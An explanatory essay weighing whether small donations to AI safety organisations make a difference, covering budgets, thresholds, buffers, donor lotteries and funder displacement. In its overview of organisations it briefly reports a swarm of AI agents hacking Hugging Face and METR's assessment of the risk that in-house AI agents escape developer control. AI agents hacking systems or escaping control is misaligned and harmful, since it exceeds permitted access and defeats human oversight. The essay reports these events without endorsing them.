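# Whether Small Donations to AI Safety Organisations Make a Difference

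## What counts as a small donation, and what it would mean for one to matter

AI safety is research, policy work and campaigning aimed at preventing serious harm from artificial intelligence. These harms include accidents, deliberate misuse, and the loss of human control over systems more capable than the people running them. Some in the field think the worst case is human extinction. AI companies, universities and governments employ some of the people who do this work. Many of the others work at nonprofits that depend on donations. These nonprofits' donors include foundations and billionaires, as well as individuals who give tens, hundreds or a few thousand dollars a year.

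People who follow the field disagree about whether small donations achieve anything. The doubt is understandable, because the largest funder expects to commit over $1 billion to AI safety in 2026, according to Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), and a $1,000 donation is about a millionth of that.

In this dispute, a small donation means up to about $10,000 a year from one person, and usually far less. One example is the December 2025 fundraiser run by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that warns against building superintelligent AI. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports that about 350 people gave a total of $1.8 million, and that only about 50 of them gave $5,000 or more.

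### What the organisations do

Technical groups study AI models directly. Transluce, a nonprofit lab, builds software for searching the huge logs AI systems produce for strange or unwanted behaviour. It says more than 25 organisations, including several AI companies, have used its main tool. METR tests what AI models can do. According to its *Why donate?*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in its pilot assessment of the risk that AI agents inside the companies could escape their developers' control. *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) reports that Redwood Research, a lab that Coefficient Giving helped start and still funds, was one of the two main outside groups OpenAI turned to when a swarm of AI agents hacked the developer platform Hugging Face in July 2026.

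Policy researchers work out what governments and companies could do. A team at MIRI has drafted an international agreement to halt the race to superintelligence. Forethought, a small research group, studies how a few people might use AI to seize power. Epoch AI collects data on AI progress and, according to its *Support us* page, neither lobbies nor recommends policies.

Field-building means training, recruiting and supporting people to work on AI safety. MATS and SPAR, two programmes listed in *Math for AI safety* (2026), pair newcomers with mentors for a first research project.

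Advocates try to influence politicians and the public. The AI Policy Institute polls American voters, takes the results to members of Congress and talks to the press. Some organisations do more than one kind of work. MIRI employs policy researchers, still supports a little technical work, and spent much of 2025 promoting a bestselling book by two of its leaders.

### What their money buys

A small donation mostly buys people's time. METR spent $8.2 million in 2024, about half of it on pay, according to the tax data in ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*. MIRI (2025) projected a budget of around $8 million for 2026, with two thirds going to people. The AI Policy Institute puts core staff at about 55% of its $3.87 million budget. Apart Research, which is much smaller, appealed for $954,800 to fund a year's work, 73% of it to pay eight staff, according to *Why is Apart Research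 suddenly in dire need of funding*. Averaged over every hour of the year, $1,000 would cover about nine hours of Apart's budget and a little over one hour of MIRI's.

Pay also creates the pressure on budgets. In *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes*, METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, wrote that the main limit on METR's work was hiring excellent researchers and engineers, and that fundraising limits hiring to some degree because AI companies offer such high pay.

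Technical groups also need computing power. Transluce would put 60% of new money into its existing research, which includes hiring engineers and increasing its computing budget tenfold. Epoch AI lists a separate $600,000 grant from July 2026 for computing alone. AI companies donate some computing, and MATS's *Financial Transparency* page lists $120,000 worth of access to OpenAI's products in 2026. Britain's AI Security Institute and its partners have assembled £27 million for research on alignment (making AI systems do what their developers intend), which the institute describes as paying for "people, time, compute and collaboration".

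A donation of $1,000 could be enough to fund a computational paper. Such a paper can cost less than that, according to *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), while a rigorous study of how people interact with AI can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. The lower figure can hardly include the researchers' salaries. It is probably the cost of running the experiments for someone who already has an income, as a fair number of students and newcomers do.

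### Where a small donor can give

The biggest funders are mostly closed to a donor of this size. Coefficient Giving wants partners who give more than $250,000 a year, Longview Philanthropy opens its private funds to donors giving at least $100,000, and Lightcone Commons, a new joint grantmaking round, asks for donors who think there is some real chance they will distribute $50,000, according to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*. That leaves five routes for a small donor.

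The simplest way to donate is to give to an organisation directly. Gifts on MATS's donor list for 2025 range from $400 to $11.8 million. Some organisations restrict who can give to them. METR, for example, cannot accept gifts from employees of frontier AI companies, a rule that protects its independence but excludes some of the most likely donors.

A pooled fund collects gifts from many people and lets appointed grantmakers choose the recipients. The main one open to small donors is the Transformative AI Fund, which EA Funds launched in August 2026 after closing its predecessor. Its grants typically run from $10,000 to $150,000, and its team is new and has no track record yet. Giving What We Can thinks pooled funds run by specialist grantmakers are generally the best choice in a field that moves quickly and where impact is hard to measure. Its *Transformative AI Fund* page lists the fund,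 but the charity has not yet evaluated it and does not carry over its good opinion of the old fund.

On Manifund's platform, anyone can read a project's proposal, see its funding goal and contribute. Between January and 1 November 2026, donors there gave about $7 million to about 167 projects. That is an average of $42,000 each, so $1,000 is a small but noticeable share, about 2%, of an average project's funding. Donors who don't want to choose projects themselves can back a regrantor instead. Under the scheme described in *Manifund 2025 Regrants* (2025), regrantors are people with expertise in the field who each have a budget of $100,000 or more and give early projects $5,000 to $50,000.

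The other two routes are political. Most of the groups above are charities under section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code. Their donors can deduct gifts, but the law limits how much they may lobby. A donor can instead give to a 501(c)(4), or social welfare organisation, which may lobby without limit but whose donors get no deduction. Barnes pointed out that various grantmakers fund only or mainly 501(c)(3)s. This is some reason to expect that individual donors can find neglected opportunities among 501(c)(4)s. The other political route is to give to a candidate who favours AI regulation. US law caps how much each donor can give directly to a campaign, known as hard money, so a billionaire can't give more than anyone else.

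### Three questions in one

"Does my gift make a difference?" runs together three questions that can have different answers.

One way a small donation can matter is by changing what the organisation does. In December 2025 MIRI said it might hire one or two people for its communications team or many more, depending partly on its budget. Donations could plausibly affect that decision. MIRI raised $3.4 million against a target of $6 million, including matching money. Then an anonymous donor offered $2.9 million to complete the goal, and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, gave $10 million. Someone who had given $1,000 earlier could reasonably ask what it had added, and whether the anonymous donor would have given more without it (donors call this displacement, or "funging").

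The case for small donations looks better when a project does not exist yet. EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund* argues that a first grant of $25,000 can decide whether a pilot runs at all, because funding at that size is often all or nothing. EA Funds makes this argument while asking for money, but the arithmetic supports it. A $1,000 donation is a twenty-fifth of such a grant and about an eight-thousandth of MIRI's yearly budget.

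Whether the organisation's work changes the risk from AI is a separate question. Transluce thinks its most likely failure is moderate success that does not "move the needle", in which it builds good tools that people use but nobody understands AI systems fundamentally better. A donor could fund all of that work without reducing the risk. The AI Policy Institute counts over 30 members of Congress who have publicly engaged with the prospect of superhuman AI or loss of control, and claims substantial credit. Even if that claim is right, those members still have to pass legislation that works. It can also be unclear whether an organisation's work raises or lowers the risk. Epoch AI, for example, acknowledges that many of its projects may help to advance the technology.

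The remaining question is whether the gift does more good than the donor's other options, such as giving to another AI safety group, saving the money to give later, or supporting a cause unrelated to AI. GiveWell, which looks for highly cost-effective programmes to save and improve lives, committed $418 million in grants in 2025, according to its *Scaling Our Impact, With Support From a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026). A $1,000 gift to AI safety could help a group hire and slightly reduce the danger, yet still do less good than the same amount given to GiveWell. It could also do more good, if enough is at stake. Two donors who agree on every fact about AI may still disagree about which gift is better, because they value distant or unlikely benefits differently.

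### Four terms

Arguments about giving lean on a few words from economics, and MIRI's fundraiser happens to illustrate most of them.

"Marginal" refers to the next dollar, as opposed to the average dollar already spent. Forethought's *2025 Fundraiser* (2025) set out a baseline budget for 2026 of $4.1 million, with about 13 staff, and an expansion budget of $5.1 million, with about 16. Forethought already had enough money to cover the baseline until mid-December 2026, so a further $1,000 went toward the three extra posts or a longer reserve. Each extra post cost about $330,000 a year, so $1,000 would pay for about a three-hundredth of one.

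Counterfactual impact is the difference between what happens with the gift and what would have happened without it. For example, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a large grantmaker in the field, promised to match the first $1.6 million that donors gave to MIRI dollar for dollar. Donors gave $1.8 million, so if any one of them had given $1,000 less, MIRI would still have received the full match and would have had $1,000 less, not $2,000 less.

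Nobody knew that in December. Before Christmas Day, MIRI had received only about $515,000. Donors facing that kind of uncertainty can decide using expected value, which is the sum of each possible result's value multiplied by its probability. If a donor thought there was a one in four chance that the appeal would fall short of $1.6 million, the expected match on $1,000 was 0.25 × $1,000, or $250.

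Room for more funding is how much more an organisation or field could spend before further money does markedly less good. MIRI wanted two years of reserves ($16 million) and expected to finish 2025 with $10 million, so a $1,000 donation that December fell well within the gap. By June 2026 the large gifts had roughly tripled its reserves, and another $1,000 would probably have stayed in the bank unless MIRI expanded its plans, as it intended to. Room for more funding depends on people as much as on money. Forethought was still interviewing when it published *Forethought has room for more funding*, so it said only that it might soon be "funding constrained", meaning that it would like to hire more people than it had money to hire.

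### What the evidence can and cannot reach

No study can measure how a gift changes the risk of an AI catastrophe. Such a catastrophe happens once or not at all, and a world that avoids it looks the same whether the risk was 1% or 30%. Researchers also can't compare that world with one in which the donor kept the money. Even if they could measure the risk directly, the effect of $1,000 among more than a billion dollars would be too small to detect. The effects of malaria charities are much easier to measure, because researchers can give bed nets to some villages before others and compare the number of deaths.

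People can observe the steps in between, such as a post filled, a paper published, a company using a tool, or a legislator's vote. *Using forecasts to inform donation decisions* (2026) considered 18 public funding proposals at three levels of giving: nothing, part of the goal, and the full goal. It used outcomes that somebody could later check. For Transluce, the outcome was whether a leading AI company or a government institute would document using its tools in an official evaluation of a model. The comparison with giving nothing matters most, since other donors may fund the project anyway. The method left out projects that did not fit such a test, including efforts to raise public awareness, so it misses much of what advocates do.

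Different kinds of evidence bear on different links in the chain from a donation to a safer technology. Funding records show how much money there is and who gives it, but not what would have happened without a particular donor. The best clues to that are how large funders respond to other people's gifts and how they judge whether a group needs more money. Histories of small grants trace what a sum paid for, often in persuasive detail, but people report successes more often than failures. Experiments handle the counterfactual properly by comparing randomly chosen groups, but they test only early links, such as whether an appeal raises more money or whether a message changes someone's mind. Political donations lead to outcomes that officials count in public, such as votes cast and seats won, but those outcomes are also many steps away from a safer technology.

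Numerical models are the only evidence that covers every step from a donation to its effect on the risk of catastrophe, and they use estimates where observations are missing. Theoretical arguments can help donors judge whether a tiny share of a large effect is worth funding, but they assume that the effect exists. Surveys of people in the field and evidence of how hard its organisations find it to hire help with a narrower choice that many donors face, between giving money and giving their working time.

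## The theoretical argument that a small share of a large effect is worth paying for

People who defend small donations usually argue that AI safety organisations have some chance of preventing an enormous harm, and that extra money raises that chance by letting them do more work. A gift of $1,000 raises it by only a tiny amount, they argue, but a tiny share of an enormous benefit can still be worth far more than $1,000.

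The expected value of a gift is p × q × V. The first term, p, is the chance that the gift causes an extra piece of work, such as a year of someone's research, q is the chance that this work prevents the harm, and V is how good that would be. Guesses for q and V come from numerical models. Philosophers have argued mostly about p, especially about whether anyone should expect one contribution among thousands to cause anything.

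The philosopher Shelly Kagan's *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011) rejects crediting each contributor with a share of what a group achieves. A donor would be doing this if they skipped p and took credit for an eight-thousandth of whatever MIRI achieves because $1,000 is about an eight-thousandth of its yearly budget. In an example Kagan borrows from another philosopher, Derek Parfit, five people together save 25 lives, although four of them would have been enough. If each takes credit for five lives, the fifth person seems right to join in rather than save somebody else who will otherwise die. But the other four would have saved all 25 without him, so if he joins in, one more person dies.

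### Thresholds

Organisations mostly add staff one full position at a time, so a small gift tends to change either nothing or a lot. Suppose an organisation hires one researcher for a year for every $150,000 it raises. A $1,000 gift leads to an extra hire only if other donations would leave the organisation $1,000 or less short of the next $150,000. If the donor has no idea how much others will give, every shortfall up to $150,000 is about equally likely, so the chance is about 1,000 ÷ 150,000, or 1 in 150.

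If the gift takes the organisation over the threshold, it produces a whole year of research. A 1-in-150 chance of that averages out to a little under two working days, which is also what $1,000 would buy if the organisation could hire people by the day. The threshold makes the result much less certain, but it doesn't lower the average.

Kagan made this argument about supermarket chickens. In his example, a butcher orders another crate of 25 whenever he has sold 25, so most purchases don't change how many chickens farms raise. But a shopper has a 1 in 25 chance of triggering an order for 25 more, so the expected effect of buying one chicken is that farms raise one more. The shopper doesn't need to know the size of the crate, because if it holds T chickens, the chance is 1 in T and the effect is T chickens.

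Kagan points out that the 25th shopper makes no more difference than the others. If 67 people buy chickens, the butcher orders two crates of 25, and he would still have ordered two if any one of the 67 had stayed at home, including the person who bought the 50th. Similarly, if an organisation needs $150,000 to hire someone and exactly 150 people give $1,000 each, the hire depends on every one of them, but if 170 people give, it doesn't depend on any single one. In both cases, the donor whose gift brings the total to $150,000 makes no more difference than the donor who gave first.

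The calculation assumes that people don't know whether their own contribution will push the total past a threshold. Kagan accepts that a shopper who knows for certain that 66 other people will buy chickens that day harms no chickens by buying one. Many fundraisers publish a running total, which gives donors some of the same information. On the last evening of an appeal, a donor who sees that it is $600 short can be fairly sure that $1,000 will complete it, and almost certain that $1,000 won't if it is $80,000 short.

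Some costs, such as computing, don't come in steps of $150,000. For these, the worry is that $1,000 buys an improvement too small to matter. Kagan thinks many contributions can't add up to something that matters unless at least one of them matters. His example is a torture machine with a thousand switches, each raising the current very slightly. If the victim feels nothing when every switch is off and agony when every switch is on, then at least one switch must change how he feels. Gunnemyr (2024), in *Making a vague difference*, accepts that this argument has serious flaws but defends the conclusion on other grounds. The conclusion is only that some contribution matters, so a donor also needs to know how likely it is that theirs will.

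### Buffers

The weak point in the 1 in 150 figure is the assumption that every shortfall is equally likely. *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism and the problem with the expected consequences* (Budolfson, 2018) gives the example of Richard, who makes paper T-shirts in his basement. Richard prints 20,000 at the start of each month, always sells between 14,000 and 16,000, and sells the rest cheaply to a neighbour who burns them in his stove. If he ever sold more than 18,000, he would print 25,000 the next month.

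Kagan's reasoning implies that a customer has about a 1 in 5,000 chance of triggering 5,000 extra shirts. But anyone who knows Richard's sales history would put the chance of his selling exactly 18,001 far lower, so the expected effect of buying a shirt is close to zero.

Budolfson thinks meat supply chains work in much the same way, because shops and wholesalers always have some slack. The slack can be small as long as it is reliable, much as a single vote has almost no chance of deciding a large election when one candidate has a dependable lead.

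Julia Nefsky (2018), in *Consumer Choice and Collective Impact*, credits the point about buffers to Budolfson and adds her own objection that even when a company reacts to a fall in sales, it may not react in proportion. A chicken producer could cut production a little and make up the rest by advertising or finding new buyers. She also gives the example of Tyson, an American meat company that produced an average of 40.9 million chickens a week in 2013. If Tyson reviewed its sales once a month and reacted only to a 5% shortfall, sales would have to fall short by about 8 million birds, and there is only a minute chance that one shopper's chicken would decide whether the shortfall reached that level.

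Charities have buffers too. An organisation with a year's reserves can pay for its planned hires even if an appeal goes badly. One that misses its target can delay a hire, cut travel or ask its main funder for more, and one that slightly exceeds it may leave the extra in the bank.

How much this lowers the odds depends on where the steps are. Suppose an organisation expects $500,000 from small donors, and the total follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of $50,000, so that about two times in three it lands between $450,000 and $550,000. If the steps are $150,000 apart and the organisation hires one more person at each, the chance that a $1,000 gift leads to an extra hire is roughly between 1 in 120 and 1 in 190, depending on how close the nearest step is to $500,000, so 1 in 150 is a reasonable approximation.

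Now suppose the staff have already settled next year's plans and would change them only if small donors gave $700,000. The chance falls to about 1 in 370,000. For the gift to be worth $1,000 on average, reaching $700,000 would have to lead to about $370 million of work, which is absurd for an organisation of this size.

Kagan's calculation works well for an organisation that grows step by step, but fails badly if the organisation's plans would be the same across the whole range of amounts small donors are likely to give. A donor can often find out which case applies by asking the staff what they would do differently if the appeal raised 20% more or 20% less.

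I would expect charities to fit Kagan's reasoning better than Richard does, for a simple reason.

Unlike the spare shirts that Richard burns, unspent donations stay in the bank. An organisation that ends the year with an extra $1,000 starts the next one $1,000 closer to affording a hire. Holding the money in reserve therefore delays the gift's effect rather than destroying it, unless the organisation never spends the money or a large funder cuts its own grant by the same amount. Something similar may be true of meat. *Against Inefficacy Objections* (McMullen and Halteman, 2018) defends the view that one shopper's choices have a real expected effect. Firms base their buffer stocks partly on past sales, so a purchase that leaves this month's order unchanged can still change a later one.

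Donors sometimes say that their gift will also inspire other people to give, but this is only worthwhile if those other gifts achieve something. Nefsky makes a similar point with the example of Beyoncé buying fair trade coffee and thousands of fans copying her. Most of the fans have no followers of their own, so if influence were the only good reason to buy the coffee, Beyoncé would be leading them to do something pointless.

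Even if the 1 in 150 figure is reliable, a disagreement about values remains. The gift changes nothing in 149 cases out of 150, and once the donor multiplies by q, the chance that this $1,000 prevents a catastrophe is minute. Kagan assumes that people should go by expected value, and says in a footnote that he won't try to justify this. Hedden, in *Consequentialism and Collective Action*, argues that expected value can't settle every threshold case, because some involve infinities. A donor who put an infinite value on human survival would have this problem, because every gift with any chance of helping would have the same infinite expected value. With finite values the calculation works, but a donor can still prefer a fairly certain small benefit to a minute chance of an enormous one without making any mistake about AI or arithmetic.

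### Diminishing returns

A 1 in 150 chance of causing a hire is worth less if the hire is worth less. The first researchers in a field can take the most promising problems, and later ones have to choose from what is left. A common way to model this is with a logarithm:

value = k ln(F)

F is the field's yearly funding, and k is a constant that reflects how much good the field can do with money. Each doubling of funding adds the same amount of value, k ln(2) or about 0.69k, whether funding goes from $1 million to $2 million or from $500 million to $1 billion. The value of the next dollar is the slope of this curve:

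d(value)/dF = k/F

When funding doubles, then, the next dollar does half as much good.

Suppose funding grows from $351 million a year to $1 billion, which is less than Coefficient Giving alone expects to commit in 2026. The value of the next dollar falls from k/351 million to k/1 billion, about 35% of what it was. A donor would then have to give about $2,850 to do as much good as $1,000 did before.

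Whether 35% is enough depends on how much good the donor's next best option does, so the size of the new funding can't settle the matter alone. If a gift to AI safety used to do ten times as much good as that option, it now does 3.5 times as much, and the donor should carry on. If it used to do twice as much, it now does only 0.7 times as much, and the donor should switch.

The logarithm is a convenient guess about how quickly good opportunities run out. The next dollar would be worth about 59% of what it was before if its value were inversely proportional to the square root of funding, but only 12% if it were inversely proportional to the square.

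A more serious problem is that k can change. To cancel out the fall to 35%, k would have to become about 2.85 times as large. New opportunities could raise it. For example, no one in 2023 could have paid for an investigation into what a swarm of AI agents did to Hugging Face. Rising urgency could also raise k, because if dangerous systems will arrive sooner than people thought, there is less time to do the work later and a dollar spent now matters more.

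The model can also overestimate the effect of a donation. Money can arrive faster than organisations can find researchers and managers, and until hiring catches up, the next dollar may add much less than k/F.

It is also unclear what F should include. Research from earlier years is still useful, so perhaps F should be everything the field has ever spent. If a field had already spent $2 billion when another $1 billion arrived, the next dollar would keep two thirds of its value. A donor might also care about only one part of the field. Funding for 501(c)(4)s, which some grantmakers avoid, may have grown much less than the total, so the next dollar there may have lost much less of its value.

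### Donor lotteries

Someone with $100,000 to give has advantages over someone with $2,000. The larger donor can pay for most of a year of a researcher's work, can ask an organisation directly whether the money would lead to a hire, and can justify spending weeks on the decision. A donor lottery gives small donors a chance at those advantages.

In a donor lottery, each person pays into a pot, and their chance of deciding where the whole pot goes is proportional to their payment. If the pot is $100,000, a donor who pays in $2,000 has a 2% chance. The expected amount they direct is 0.02 × $100,000, or $2,000, the same as they put in.

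A donor lottery makes research more worthwhile. Suppose that 50 hours of research would let a donor find an organisation that does 20% more good per dollar. For someone giving $2,000, that improvement is worth $400, or $8 per hour of research, while for someone giving $100,000 it is worth $20,000, or $400 per hour. Only the winner needs to do the research, so for a donor who enters $2,000 for a 2% chance of directing $100,000, the expected research time is one hour.

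The idea came from Carl Shulman, who first raised it as a challenge to people who think small donors are at a great disadvantage. In the title of a 2014 post, listed on the reference page *Donor lotteries*, he wrote that if big donors have much better opportunities, small donors "can go to Las Vegas, or Wall Street", meaning they can gamble and give a large sum if they win. But casinos take a cut, and arranging a private lottery takes time. In *Creating a donor-advised fund lottery*, Shulman (2016) proposed running a lottery through a donor-advised fund, a charitable account whose holder recommends where the money should go.

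Anyone who thinks $1,000 is too little to be useful can enter it in a donor lottery for a 1% chance of directing $100,000. If entering costs little, a small donor's expected impact per dollar can't be much lower than a large donor's.

A lottery also helps when an organisation has a buffer. In the example of the organisation that expects $500,000 from small donors and would change its plans only at $700,000, a direct gift of $1,000 has about a 1 in 370,000 chance of changing those plans. If the donor puts the $1,000 into a $200,000 lottery instead, they have a 1 in 200 chance of winning, and a gift of $200,000 would take the organisation's total past $700,000 about half the time. The chance of changing the plans is then about 1 in 400.

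Lotteries work best when the pot is small compared with the cause's total funding. In a field that receives $1 billion a year, $100,000 is too little to run into diminishing returns. Under the logarithmic model, choosing a 10% chance of $100,000 over a certain $10,000 loses only about 0.005% of the expected value. For an organisation with a budget of $50,000, the same model makes the gamble only about 60% as valuable as the certain $10,000. Donor-advised funds also give only to registered charities, so a lottery winner can't use the money to support a political candidate.

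Shulman and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, ran the first lottery. Eighteen people put in $45,650 in total, and in January 2017 a public random number generator picked Tim Telleen-Lawton, who had contributed $5,050. He gave $25,000 to CZEA, a Czech group in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. In *Donor Lottery Debrief* he wrote that he believed the money gave CZEA time, which made it easier for the group to get substantial funding elsewhere and to help organise an AI safety research programme and a summer school. This is his own judgement of the grant, and CZEA might have found the money somewhere else. He took more than three years to allocate the rest, which went to Epidemic Forecasting, a project he heard about in April 2020.

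Adam Gleave, who won the 2017 donor lottery, explained his decisions in *2017 donor lottery report* (2018) to help other donors, and noted that several of the organisations he chose still had substantial funding gaps. One of his grants went to ALLFED, which studies how to feed people after a global catastrophe. In *2018-19 Donor Lottery Report, pt. 1*, the next winner cited that grant as an example of what someone giving $100,000 or more can do for a very young organisation, but found the first attempts to do something similar somewhat disappointing.

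*Donor lotteries aren't worth the effort* questions whether a randomly chosen lottery winner could beat a professional grantmaker at EA Funds after a week of research. A few months might be enough, but that is a lot of time to spend allocating $100,000 or $200,000. A commenter replied that winners can give the money to a pooled fund, and that the lottery saves effort for everyone who loses. The reply seems right to the extent that winners know their own limits. This is hard to check because, according to the post, the last account a winner published was for the 2018–19 lottery. The comparison with EA Funds is also less clear now that a new team runs its AI fund.

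Donor lotteries never became very popular. Giving What We Can's *Donor Lottery* page lists a $2 million pot in January 2023. The benefactor who had guaranteed the pots then stopped, as the organisers confirmed in the comments on *The 2023 Giving What We Can Donor Lottery is now open*, and the next pot was $100,000. For the January 2025 draw, 21 donors put in about $108,600 towards a $200,000 pot. Giving What We Can then decided to drop the lottery, according to *GWWC is retiring 10 initiatives*. Small donors who want one now have to organise it themselves. Ten friends with $2,000 each could make a $20,000 pot, nearly enough for one of the $25,000 pilot grants that EA Funds describes.

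## How large funders respond when a small donor gives

The calculations so far mostly assumed that a $1,000 gift leaves an organisation with $1,000 more than it would otherwise have had. Displacement can make that assumption wrong, because a large funder that sees other people giving may decide the organisation needs less of its money.

Suppose someone gives $1,000 to a research group, and the group's main funder responds by giving $800 less than it had planned. The group is only $200 better off, but the funder can spend the $800 on its next best option, such as a bigger grant to another AI safety group. In effect, the donor has given $200 to the group they chose and $800 to something the funder chose.

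The value of the gift, measured in dollars' worth of the group's work, is:

value = $1,000 × [(1 − d) + d × r]

Here d is the share of the gift that the funder offsets, 0.8 in the example. The other unknown, r, is how much good a dollar does in the funder's next-best use compared with a dollar at the group. If a dollar does half as much good there, r is 0.5, and the gift is worth $200 + $800 × 0.5 = $600.

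Donors rarely know either number, so it helps to try several:

| Share offset (d) | Freed money does nothing (r = 0) | Half as good (r = 0.5) | Equally good (r = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| 0.5 | $500 | $750 | $1,000 |
| 0.8 | $200 | $600 | $1,000 |
| 1 | $0 | $500 | $1,000 |

Displacement does no harm if the funder's next-best use of the money is as good as the group. If the freed money does nothing, its full value is lost. The outcome is even worse if r is negative, which can happen when the donor and the funder disagree. For example, someone might give to a group that campaigns to halt AI development, and the funder might spend the freed $800 on research that the donor thinks speeds AI up. With r at −0.25, the harm would exactly cancel the good done by the $200.

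In 2024, Giving What We Can's page on the *Emerging Challenges Fund*, a pooled fund run by Longview Philanthropy, said that major funders would in many cases respond to the fund's grants by giving less to the same organisations. The page described this as a good thing, because those funders could then support other projects, but said that donors with different values might disagree.

### The giver's dilemma

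How much a funder offsets small donations depends partly on its policy. The best account of how funders choose that policy comes from global health, where GiveWell used to advise Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Good Ventures is also Coefficient Giving's main funder.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell who later led Open Philanthropy (Coefficient Giving's name until late 2025), described the problem in GiveWell's *Donor coordination and the "giver's dilemma"* (2014). Alice and Bob both like a charity that needs a certain sum, and each would pay all of it. If either learns that the other will pay, they can give their own money to something else, so each has a reason to hide their plans and wait for the other to go first. Karnofsky preferred that they be honest and each pay half.

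A donor once told GiveWell privately that they planned to give $1 million to SCI, a charity that treats parasitic worm infections. GiveWell thought SCI should raise $6.3 million that year, and the donor wanted it to raise up to $8.3 million. If GiveWell had stuck to its target and counted the donor's money towards it, SCI would have ended up with $6.3 million, the same as if the donor had given nothing. If the donor had kept quiet until everyone else had given, SCI would have had $7.3 million. GiveWell set the target halfway between the two, at $6.8 million. The $1 million gift therefore raised SCI's expected total by $500,000, so d was 0.5.

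Small donors can't negotiate like this. A year later, GiveWell's *Good Ventures and giving now vs. later* (2015) considered three general policies towards them.

Under "funging", Good Ventures would wait until February, see what individuals had given in December, and fill any remaining gaps. The charities would get everything they needed, but d would be 1, so individuals would have no reason to give to those charities in particular. GiveWell thought most donors wouldn't notice this unprompted, but didn't want to rely on that.

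Under "matching", Good Ventures would add a dollar for every dollar from individuals. Because the funder gives more in response to a gift, d is −1 and the formula gives $1,000 × (2 − r). If the funder's other uses for the money are just as good, r is 1 and even a genuine match adds nothing to the value of the gift, because the matching money is taken from those other uses.

Some matches don't change how much a charity receives. *The Counterfactual Validity of Donation Matching* (jefftk, 2015) describes a hypothetical foundation that wants to fill a charity's $5 million gap. It promises to match gifts up to $2.5 million, but also plans to make up any shortfall afterwards. If small donors give nothing, the charity gets $5 million from the foundation. If they give $1 million, the foundation matches it and adds another $3 million, so the charity still gets $5 million.

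GiveWell chose the third policy, "splitting", in which the funder commits in advance to a fair share and doesn't adjust it, so in principle d is zero. Good Ventures would fund all of the most valuable gaps and 50% of the other good ones, a total of about $44.4 million.

But *Annual splitting of funding gaps* (2016), by a consultant to GiveWell, pointed out that gaps can carry over from one year to the next. Suppose a $1,000 gift shrinks the gap that a charity carries into next year by $1,000. A funder that always pays half the gap will then give $500 less next year. The remaining gap is still $500 smaller, so the funder gives $250 less the year after, then $125 less, and so on. If the whole remaining gap keeps carrying over, the funder eventually gives $1,000 less in total, which offsets the entire gift.

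Critics also asked whether half was a fair share for a billionaire's foundation. Hoffman wrote in *GiveWell and the problem of partial funding* that Good Ventures' share should probably be more than 80%, because it had so much more money than everyone else. In 2016 Good Ventures dropped the policy and began setting its grants to GiveWell's charities from an overall budget rather than by the size of their funding gaps.

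Karnofsky had thought that displacement across years would be weak, partly because Good Ventures usually gave round sums. But if a funder rounds its grants to the nearest $100,000, a $1,000 gift has about a 1 in 100 chance of lowering the grant by $100,000 and otherwise changes nothing, so on average the funder still takes back $1,000. This is the same reasoning as Kagan's argument about crates of chickens, except that here it counts against the donor. Karnofsky's other point, that situations change a lot from year to year, is better, because a funder that starts from scratch each year has less reason to take last year's gifts into account.

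### The hidden zero

Budolfson and Spears (2019), in *The hidden zero problem*, gave philosophers a general way to think about displacement. Mark Budolfson is the philosopher who came up with the T-shirt example, and Dean Spears is an economist. They write the good done by an extra dollar as a product of three factors:

extra good per dollar given = (extra good per unit of extra activity) × (extra activity per dollar of extra budget) × (extra budget per dollar given)

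Charity evaluators mostly study the first two factors, which are whether the work helps people and how much of it the charity can do with more money. But if the last factor, 1 − d, is zero, the whole product is zero, however good the charity is. This happens when a wealthy backer always makes up whatever the charity lacks. The zero is "hidden" because the charity looks just as good to a donor either way, and it may be at the top of an evaluator's list precisely because it has attracted such a backer.

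Epoch AI is an example of an AI safety organisation with one clearly dominant donor, Coefficient Giving. Epoch's *Funders* page lists donations of $70,000 or more since 2022. The disclosed amounts add up to about $50.1 million, and Coefficient Giving gave about $47.8 million (96%) of that, including $22.7 million in October 2026. Coefficient Giving's share of Epoch's whole income must be lower, because the list leaves out small gifts and the size of one foundation's grant, and Epoch also does paid work for companies and governments.

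Another $1,000 to Epoch can't reduce a grant that Coefficient Giving has already made, so any displacement would come at the next one. Whether that happens depends on how the two organisations work out the amount. Several past grants were for exact sums such as $22,732,096 and $6,922,565, which suggests that they were based on a detailed budget. The donations Epoch expects from other people could well have been subtracted in that budget. If the next grant is worked out that way, the last factor could be close to zero, even if nobody at Coefficient Giving has heard of the donor. If Coefficient Giving instead decides how much to give without considering other donations, the factor is close to one.

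A donor can ask an organisation whether its main funder considers other donations when deciding how much to give it, and the organisation should be able to answer.

There is some evidence that gifts to Epoch were useful in 2024. In December of that year, *A case for donating to AI risk reduction*, by a member of Open Philanthropy's AI policy team, called Epoch "a great option" for a quick, tax-deductible gift. Epoch's founder, Jaime Sevilla, had said that small donations would pay for more short reports and data analyses. But Epoch has since received another $34.6 million from Coefficient Giving, so it may well have already paid for the reports that small donors would have funded.

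### What happens to the freed money

Budolfson and Spears worried that many gifts to global health charities do little except save billionaires money. Whether that is bad depends on what the billionaires do with the savings.

Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, argued in 2021 that small donors could do about as much good per dollar as a foundation with a full-time research staff, without doing any research themselves. He argued that this holds even if large funders offset the donors' gifts. He imagined someone giving $1,000 to the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group at the University of California, Berkeley. If the foundation Open Philanthropy doesn't react, the group has $1,000 more, which should do about as much good as the last $1,000 that Open Philanthropy gave it. If Open Philanthropy gives the group $1,000 less in response, it can spend the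 money on something else about equally good.

Todd thinks r is close to 1, so d hardly matters. There is good reason to expect this from a careful funder that is short of money. If the last dollar did more good at one group than at another, the funder could do more good by moving money to the first group, and it would keep doing so until the last dollar did about the same amount of good at each.

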